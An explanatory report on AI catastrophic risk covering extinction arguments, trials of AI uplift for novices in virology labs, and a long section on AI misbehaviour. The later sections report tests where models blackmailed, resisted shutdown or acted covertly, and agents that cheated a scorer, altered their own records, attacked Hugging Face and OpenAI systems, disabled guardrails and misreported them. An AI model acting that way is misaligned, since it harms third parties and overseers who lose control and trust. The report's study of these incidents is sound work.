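The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument about a single disease of a familiar kind. Their argument is weaker against an attacker who could strike repeatedly, or against something like mirror bacteria, which might persist in the environment and reach people despite ordinary quarantine. ÓhÉigeartaigh says that human extinction may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out. For pathogens, the evidence supports little more than that. A forecast that a pandemic will kill a large share of humanity is much easier to defend than a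 forecast that one will kill everybody.

### Routes that nobody has listed

RAND examined three routes to extinction, but an advanced AI might find another. The Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why such an AI would keep to those three, and says RAND's researchers were in effect trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. This is a fair criticism of any claim that AI could not kill everyone. Nuclear weapons may be unable to do so, but we can infer little from that about technologies that do not exist yet.

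However, the criticism does not show that another route exists. An amateur playing the best chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move, because such programs have beaten strong players many times. There is no such record of contests between humanity and a superior intelligence. Even the best chess program would lose to a competent amateur if it started with only a king and a few pawns against a full set of pieces. Similarly, how AI would fare against humanity would depend on how much money, machinery and human help it had.

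Readers who commented on the Observatory's post made a similar complaint. One wrote that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked why the post did not describe a single strategy that RAND had missed.

The Observatory's other argument is better because it does not depend on unknown technology. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands surrendered with a population of nine million, roughly 8,000 inhabitants for each person killed. An AI that gained control of humanity in this way could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with the survivors, and could kill them by simple methods. RAND's calculations would not apply to that case, because they measure how hard it is to kill people who are still free to resist.

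Rotterdam shows that a threat can make a government surrender, but not that the whole world would do the same. German troops were already inside the country, and most Dutch people could expect to live through an occupation. People who expected an AI to kill everyone after they surrendered would have much less reason to give in, though the AI could conceal its intentions. The occupation also ended within five years, partly because foreign armies drove the Germans out. A worldwide takeover might be harder to achieve than the conquest of one country, but it might also be much harder to reverse, because no foreign armies would be left to help.

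The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly says there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. If someone answers every obstacle by saying that a superintelligence would find a way around it, no evidence about obstacles could change their mind. This argument may justify some caution about the unknown, but not a high probability.

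The claim that AI could never kill everyone is also hard to test, because the only complete test of either claim would be to build such a system and see what happens. But many of the claims in between are testable. Engineers can test whether robots can maintain a power station without people. Security researchers can study whether an AI system can acquire money, hire helpers or copy itself without anyone noticing. RAND's list of four requirements is useful even to people who disagree with RAND's conclusion, because each requirement that AI systems meet removes one reason to doubt that they could cause extinction.

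### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe includes some outcomes that people survive, so a study of extinction covers only part of the risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) considers extinction, collapse without recovery, and "disempowerment", a permanent loss of influence by people who might still be healthy and prosperous.

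They break a disaster caused by AI into steps. Something goes wrong, it has serious effects, those effects spread, and people fail to stop them. The result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. If people then fail to preserve or recover what they need, the catastrophe becomes existential.

A power failure shows how harm might spread. Communications depend on electricity, and food deliveries and emergency services depend on communications. If repair crews cannot talk to each other, the power stays off for longer, which makes the communications failure worse. Researchers have studied such cascades in models of connected networks. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that these models do not show whether the survivors of a cascade could rebuild. Each step needs its own evidence, even when the evidence for an earlier step is strong.

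In their main example, a misaligned system has to get past six barriers. Its designers fail to give it the right goals, tests don't reveal the problem, and limits on its access don't contain it. Regulators or managers then fail to prevent its use, nobody stops it in time, and society doesn't recover. Other dangers may skip some of these barriers. For instance, a system that helps a murderer may be doing what its user asked.

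Six barriers offer strong protection only if they fail for different reasons. With hypothetical numbers, if each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all six fail together one time in a million. Adding a 1% chance that a single cause disables all of them, such as a system able to deceive testers, managers and regulators, raises the chance of total failure to slightly more than 1%, about 10,000 times as high. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore put more weight on what safeguards have in common than on how many there are.

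These studies conclude that the risk of extinction must be argued for separately from the risk of other disasters. Neither superhuman intelligence nor the collapse of global institutions is enough to show that everyone would die, because people live in many places and do not all depend on the same infrastructure. Human disempowerment does not need this separate argument, since it could happen gradually and without any disaster.

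But an argument for permanent disempowerment has to explain why no later generation could regain control, whereas extinction is permanent by definition. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Nobody could show with certainty beforehand that the loss would be permanent. This is a good reason to be tentative about the probability, but not to wait for proof, since by then it would be too late to act.

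They do not estimate the risk, and many of their equations are labels for things that nobody knows how to measure. One of them is still helpful for reading other people's estimates:

existential risk = chance of a catastrophe × chance that humanity does not recover from it + chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe

"Recover" here means avoiding all three permanent outcomes. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, humanity has a 95% chance of recovering from one, and the chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe is 2%. The total chance of a permanent outcome is then 10% × 5% + 2%, or 2.5%. Food stores and shelters that raised the chance of recovery to 99% would cut the catastrophe term from 0.5% to 0.1%, but the total would fall only to 2.1%.

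With these invented numbers, most of the risk comes from a future where nobody needs a shelter. Reducing that part of the risk would require people to keep the expertise, legal authority and working alternatives needed to replace an AI system they had come to depend on.

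## Trials of how much AI helps people with dangerous biology

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how many in each group succeed. Both groups need internet access, because a chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would find gives an attacker nothing new.

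Most of the evidence on AI and biology comes from written tests that researchers give directly to AI systems. A high score shows that a system can answer expert questions, but not that a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, or be able to carry out the right one in a laboratory. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist interviewed in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on the way to an attack. She says the end-to-end risk is very hard to test, so researchers measure parts of it.

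### Written tests of virology

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, it has 322 questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments, a skill nobody can learn from a textbook alone. In 2025 SecureBio gave parts of it to three dozen leading experts, who averaged 22%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best AI system beat 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities. By spring 2026 the latest systems scored between 55% and 61%.

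The experts' low average partly reflects strict marking. Tests of this kind list four to ten statements per question, and an answer is right only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and, unlike in a real laboratory, could not ask a colleague.

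The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, so according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. That report counts 279 questions, not 322, and uses only the 107 that need no images, so scores from different documents may not be comparable.

Most other public biology tests have become too easy for AI systems. The research organisation Epoch AI found that systems mostly scored below expert level in early 2023 but soon approached perfect scores, though not on the virology test. A test that every new system passes cannot show whether the newest one is more dangerous than the last.

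In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that leading models could reliably generate protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly pathogen takes far more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

### Novices working at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners can use the knowledge in AI systems. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them computer-based tasks from eight sets. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and with only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer design and coding tasks, usually one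 each, with or without AI. People with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Novices got over 17% of answers right with AI and about 5% without, after adjustment for differences between people and tasks. The share of right answers was therefore about 3.5 times as high with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure compares odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one.

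| Task set | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One coding task in biology | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On three of the four tests with an expert score, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. On the virology test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. This is good evidence that AI can bring novices up to the level of unassisted experts on written tests. It is weaker evidence about the gap between novices and experts when both use AI, because the experts here didn't use it.

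AI helped on every set except Long-Form Virology. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone received the most important scientific paper at the start, which left less for AI to add. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

AI systems working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best system scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Novices who deferred more to the AI tended to do better, which suggests that some novices overruled correct answers from the AI.

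Nearly 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. This conclusion goes too far, at least for the virology test, because a model has little reason to refuse questions that contain no explicitly hazardous material. The written results also come from only ten people. Some participants had worked on testing or prompting AI models, so they may have been better at using them than most beginners.

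### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of AI assistance for novices in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their non-profit, Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. Before learning which group they were in, all participants had four hours of training in how to use AI. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

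The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the virus that participants tried to produce cannot reproduce by itself. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but nobody told them which procedures or materials to use. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

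Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues set its main measure as success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. These are the success rates for everyone who took part, including those who dropped out.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
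| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but there were some signs that AI helped. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and in the four tasks after the warm-up it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others. That difference is statistically significant, but it is one of several comparisons, and excluding dropouts weakens random assignment's protection against bias.

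### How to read four successes against five

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In a separate survey, specialists and superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate short-range forecasts, predicted 12% and 27%. Both groups did much worse. Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group succeeded, so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

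The completion rate in the AI group was 0.79 times the rate in the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

Hong and colleagues calculated that, with success this rare, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant nine or ten completions in the AI group instead of about five. The trial is still strong evidence against a very large effect. If AI had made success five times as likely, about 25 people in the AI group should have completed the core tasks, but only four did.

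The researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. It allows for differences in people's laboratory skill and assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related but not identical. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. This is a best guess and not a confirmed finding, because they chose the analysis after the trial in response to the low number of successes.

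The upper limit of 2.62 applies to one task, and an attack would require many. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.7 times as high. The model's estimate for the three core tasks in the trial is lower, at 1.32 times, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. One reason to expect a smaller increase is that the AI group did no better at assembling DNA.

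### Wrong advice from the models

One explanation for the result is that the models gave good advice but beginners lacked the tacit knowledge to follow it, the skill that people acquire only by practising. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND tested this explanation against the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

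They looked closely at the task of assembling DNA, which begins with choosing materials, a step people can do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded at the task, so it looked as if the other 44 had the right plan but failed in the lab.

The notebooks show that many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore perhaps as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% implied by the original count. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had gone wrong before the hands-on work began, though some of them might have failed later anyway.

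Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem. Their AI group requested its first materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, who led the trial with a colleague from the evaluation group METR, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

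Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is a strong reason not to treat the 2025 result as a lasting limit on how much AI can help beginners. But better advice might not help everyone, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

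Both teams used models from mid-2025, so the age of the models does not explain why AI helped so much more at a computer than in the lab. The type of question probably explains part of the difference. Experts write the test questions and include the details that matter. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention and may not recognise a wrong answer.

Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to look at. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

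Different baseline success rates also limit the comparison. Novices with only the internet got about 5% of the computer-based answers right, which left room for a very large increase. In the laboratory, 55% of the internet group grew cells successfully, so even a perfect assistant could not have doubled that rate. This limit does not apply to the harder laboratory tasks, where most people in both groups failed.

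Neither trial closely resembles an attack. Active Site's trial was easier in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project. But the trial was harder in other ways. Participants had to work alone, could not study between sessions and had to stop after eight weeks, while an attacker could recruit helpers and keep trying for years.

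### Trials that nobody has published

No published laboratory trial has tested novices with 2026 models. METR (2026) puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another leading biology benchmark. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year and AI companies released two new leading models during its eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that current systems could do.

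A repeat of the trial could change expert opinion considerably. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that they would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift.

The other large gap in these trials is trained biologists. AI might help them more than novices at the bench, because they can ask better questions and spot more errors, or less, because they may already know most of what it would tell them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* suggests doctoral students as a group for future trials. Anthropic has tested how well biologists with doctorates write plans. Those who had a 2026 model wrote better plans than those who had only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

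### Virus genomes designed with AI

AI could affect biological risk through genome design as well as through chatbots. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used Evo 1 and Evo 2, which are language models for genomes, to design complete virus genomes. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, 16 of the designs became working viruses that infected and killed bacteria.

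The parts of a virus genome have to work together, and a single fault can make the whole genome useless. The experiment shows that AI can now design complete genomes that work. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, describe the experiment as the first use of this technology to create an organism not seen in nature.

This work does not show that AI can design a virus that causes disease in people. Viruses that infect bacteria do not infect human cells. A human virus would also have to withstand the immune system and spread from person to person, and researchers can't test those abilities in a dish of bacteria. The work also does not show that beginners could do the same, because skilled scientists built and tested the designs in a well-equipped laboratory.

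The Stanford result makes it easier to imagine AI designing something worse than anything in nature, but killing bacteria in a laboratory is far from causing a pandemic. Some scientists are particularly worried about training models on data that links a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for building several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon.

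### What the developers have concluded

AI companies have had to act without waiting for better trials. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its most capable system as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could provide such help. Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out that their models could do so. Anthropic's decision drew partly on its own trials with novices, which Zhang and colleagues say had only about eight to ten participants.

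In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had reached its threshold for help with non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons. Help with novel weapons could matter more, because it might make the worst possible attack deadlier.

These are companies' judgements about their own products. A company might understate a danger to avoid restrictions on a profitable model, or overstate it to make the model look powerful. Anthropic's conclusion about known weapons does not necessarily conflict with the laboratory trial, because the models Anthropic judged were about a year newer than most of those the novices used, and the trial did not rule out a moderate effect even for the older models.

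### Suspicious use

Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that between December and August it had disrupted five cases of people using its models in ways that could help develop biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens write that two of the cases involved researchers seeking help with experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Such work can be legitimate, and Anthropic acknowledged that intent is hard to determine, especially when skilled users hide their motives.

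Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are conducting significant research with both peaceful and military uses and routinely get around its access controls. It said they were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Because Anthropic found these cases itself, they cannot show how common such use is. But they suggest that trials limited to novices leave out some of the most important users. A state laboratory already has trained staff and equipment, so even modest help from AI could matter more there than a large improvement in a beginner's test score.

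## What AI systems have done in tests and in use

Hadshar found the evidence for misaligned power-seeking inconclusive in 2023, but many more cases have been recorded since. Since 2025, AI systems have resisted shutdown in tests, cheated on tasks and tried to hide it, and broken into other companies' computers without being asked to. No system is known to have sought lasting power over people, and none of the systems in these cases could have held it.

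### Tests of blackmail, shutdown and deception

In its 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave 16 leading models access to the email of a fictional company. In the best-known version, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid failure.

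Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested resistance to shutdown more directly that year. Models worked through simple maths problems until a notice warned them that the computer would shut down if they asked for another problem. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the test with clearer instructions, which said that obeying the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and the models stopped resisting. This suggests that the models had been trying to complete their task, not to preserve themselves. The result is reassuring about their motives and shows that clear instructions help, but a system can resist shutdown just to finish its task, as Russell's coffee-fetching robot would.

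Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. The usual objection to such tests is that the setting provokes the behaviour, because the training data includes many stories about rogue machines and an email about an affair next to one about a shutdown looks like the start of such a story. If that were the whole explanation, models should behave worse when they identify the situation as staged. The large gap in the other direction suggests that it is not, though what a model writes does not prove what it believes.

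Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) gave models reasons to act covertly, for example by breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's o3 did so 13% of the time, and training it to follow written rules against deception cut the rate to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more likely to state that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

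METR found cheating even in tests without dramatic scenarios. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's study, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. About 25 of the 44 misalignment incidents that METR analysed included deception, and in five of them the deception could have fooled a user who looked closely. Something had already gone wrong in all 44 cases, so they don't show how often agents deceive people in general. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* reports that METR thought agents could secretly start small operations of their own but would not withstand a thorough investigation.

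An experiment in October 2026 shows both sides of the dispute about provocation. The research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to maths problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the maths test in question, and that some posed as its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and went back to the real one.

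Trajectory Labs said the agents were running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The impossible task and the relentless instructions clearly encouraged the agents to behave this way, but nobody told them to attack a website or impersonate anyone. Customers also set impossible tasks, usually without knowing it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented case of AI agents acting outside their instructions. OpenAI published its own account and let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. The researchers' findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

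The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. This is impossible for many of the programs, 30–40% by one estimate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

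The agents were supposed to work alone, but on 8 July one that was stuck on one of these tasks posted a request for help where others could see it. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale.

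The agents had worked out the hidden text within hours by cheating. They kept going because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so they could have submitted the answer and passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

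Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Each agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
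| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

They did not have time to check these labels carefully. Still, the ranking matches the messages they read themselves.

The degree of cooperation was new. Agents divided up the work, set rules about who could change shared files, and used digital signatures to prove who had sent a message. One agent running short of computing time handed its notes to another with more, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. Cooperation sometimes failed. Agents overwrote one another's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead.

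Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part, and one stopped a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would have meant manipulating a real person. But over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found between three and six transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

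At least a fifth of the agents were interested in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small alterations, apparently made to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. However, the investigators had only six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

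Most of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. One agent that lost access decided to wait, and another told its peers that the login details no longer worked. Agents then went back to OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster before the company began stopping them on 19 July. An OpenAI team had seen signs of unauthorised messages in late May, but the people who later handled the security problem did not understand the significance of those signs.

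### Where the behaviour came from

OpenAI's investigation suggests that training had encouraged several of the habits behind the attack. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and were rewarded for it. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training other agents to work in teams, a legitimate skill that spread to settings where it was unwanted.

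This is much stronger evidence for Carlsmith's worry about unintended goals than the boat that went round in circles. The agents in July could explain what their developers wanted and still did something else. The behaviour also persisted when the task was more complicated than a game, which weakens one reason for doubting the early examples.

The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off the protections it gives the public, set tasks that could not be solved, and let some agents run for days. In a later test, the tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when the company added the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on the July tests, and the company says that system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI produced these figures itself,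 after the fact, when it knew what to look for.

So ordinary use is probably much safer than the test was, at least with these models. But a behaviour that has become a hundred times rarer can still occur when a company runs millions of agents. Developers may also loosen restrictions on a new model to measure what it can do, as OpenAI did here.

### Incidents at Anthropic and later at OpenAI

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it made a further disclosure in September. Four models were involved, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, which describes the company's October filing with US regulators. A testing partner had accidentally left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions said they had no internet access. In one case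 a model took over an administrator's account, changed settings and viewed somebody's personal information.

Anthropic found no evidence that these models worked together, tried to escape oversight or wanted anything beyond completing the test. An agent that attacks a computer because it mistakenly believes the computer is part of an exercise is less worrying than one that knows the target is real and attacks anyway. But Anthropic's first explanation went too far. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up and not of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that claim.

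More incidents became public in the autumn. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on somebody else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and obtained data they had no permission to see. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and judged these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

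Britain's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, saw similar behaviour, with 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). In September 2026 Reuters, following the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI has also begun to publish incidents regularly. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first batch, which includes an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". In October, *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (Collins, 2026) reported that agents had disabled their safeguards and then told researchers that the safeguards were still on. That would be more troubling than the July agents' deception, because it misled people about the controls meant to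 contain the system.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports the latest case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions. If so, a safety measure caused a new fault that nobody predicted.

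Nobody has a reliable count of such incidents. A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November alleges at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI disputes the allegations as presented. In September, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) quoted an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. One cannot calculate a rate from either number without knowing how many runs the companies searched and how trivial most of the episodes were. Known cases have also risen partly because companies started looking for them.

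People may now also be too quick to blame AI. When computer failures hit Microsoft, American air traffic control and a large bank in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* attributes the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a network capacity problem.

### How close the agents came to seeking power

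The July attack provides some evidence for instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Nobody had programmed the agents to value access for its own sake, but two-thirds of those in the sample sought infrastructure or login details that might be useful, and many had no clear idea how the attack would help with their own task. OpenAI says that some stopped thinking about their task and collected whatever might strengthen the group.

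But the agents sought access in order to pass a test. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they planned to control people or to keep what they had gained after the test. Some agents accepted the end of their own run, and even hastened it, when other agents asked them to. A system that prioritized its own survival would be unlikely to do that. However, the group benefited from these sacrifices, so the agents' indifference to their own survival made the group harder to stop.

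They could not have kept power in any case, because their computing time was limited, they depended on machines that OpenAI owned, and both companies eventually shut them out. The attack killed nobody. It hurt one company, whose security team, according to California's lawsuit, spent two weeks dealing with the consequences. This fell far short of the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and even further short of the permanent loss of human control in his fifth.

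It is unknown whether these agents would have done something worse if it had served their purpose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had listed this question among those a full inquiry should answer, but OpenAI's agreement with the investigators left it out. Some agents refused to take certain actions, such as rebooting Hugging Face's machines. Others dropped their objections as soon as another agent gave them permission.

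Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Both are predictions about later systems, and how seriously to take them depends a good deal on how fast AI is becoming able to carry out long projects without help.

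### How long a task AI can complete alone

METR gives AI systems a set of mostly software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. A system's "50% time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds at half the tasks that take a person two hours. This does not mean that it can work unattended for that long.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
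|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR published these figures between January and May 2026, and a correction in March cut some recent ones by up to 20%. The figures increase at least 270-fold from the first row to the last, a span of three years, which is one doubling every four to five months. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Claude Mythos Preview might therefore have been somewhat or far better than the table shows.

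*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that AI does worse at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

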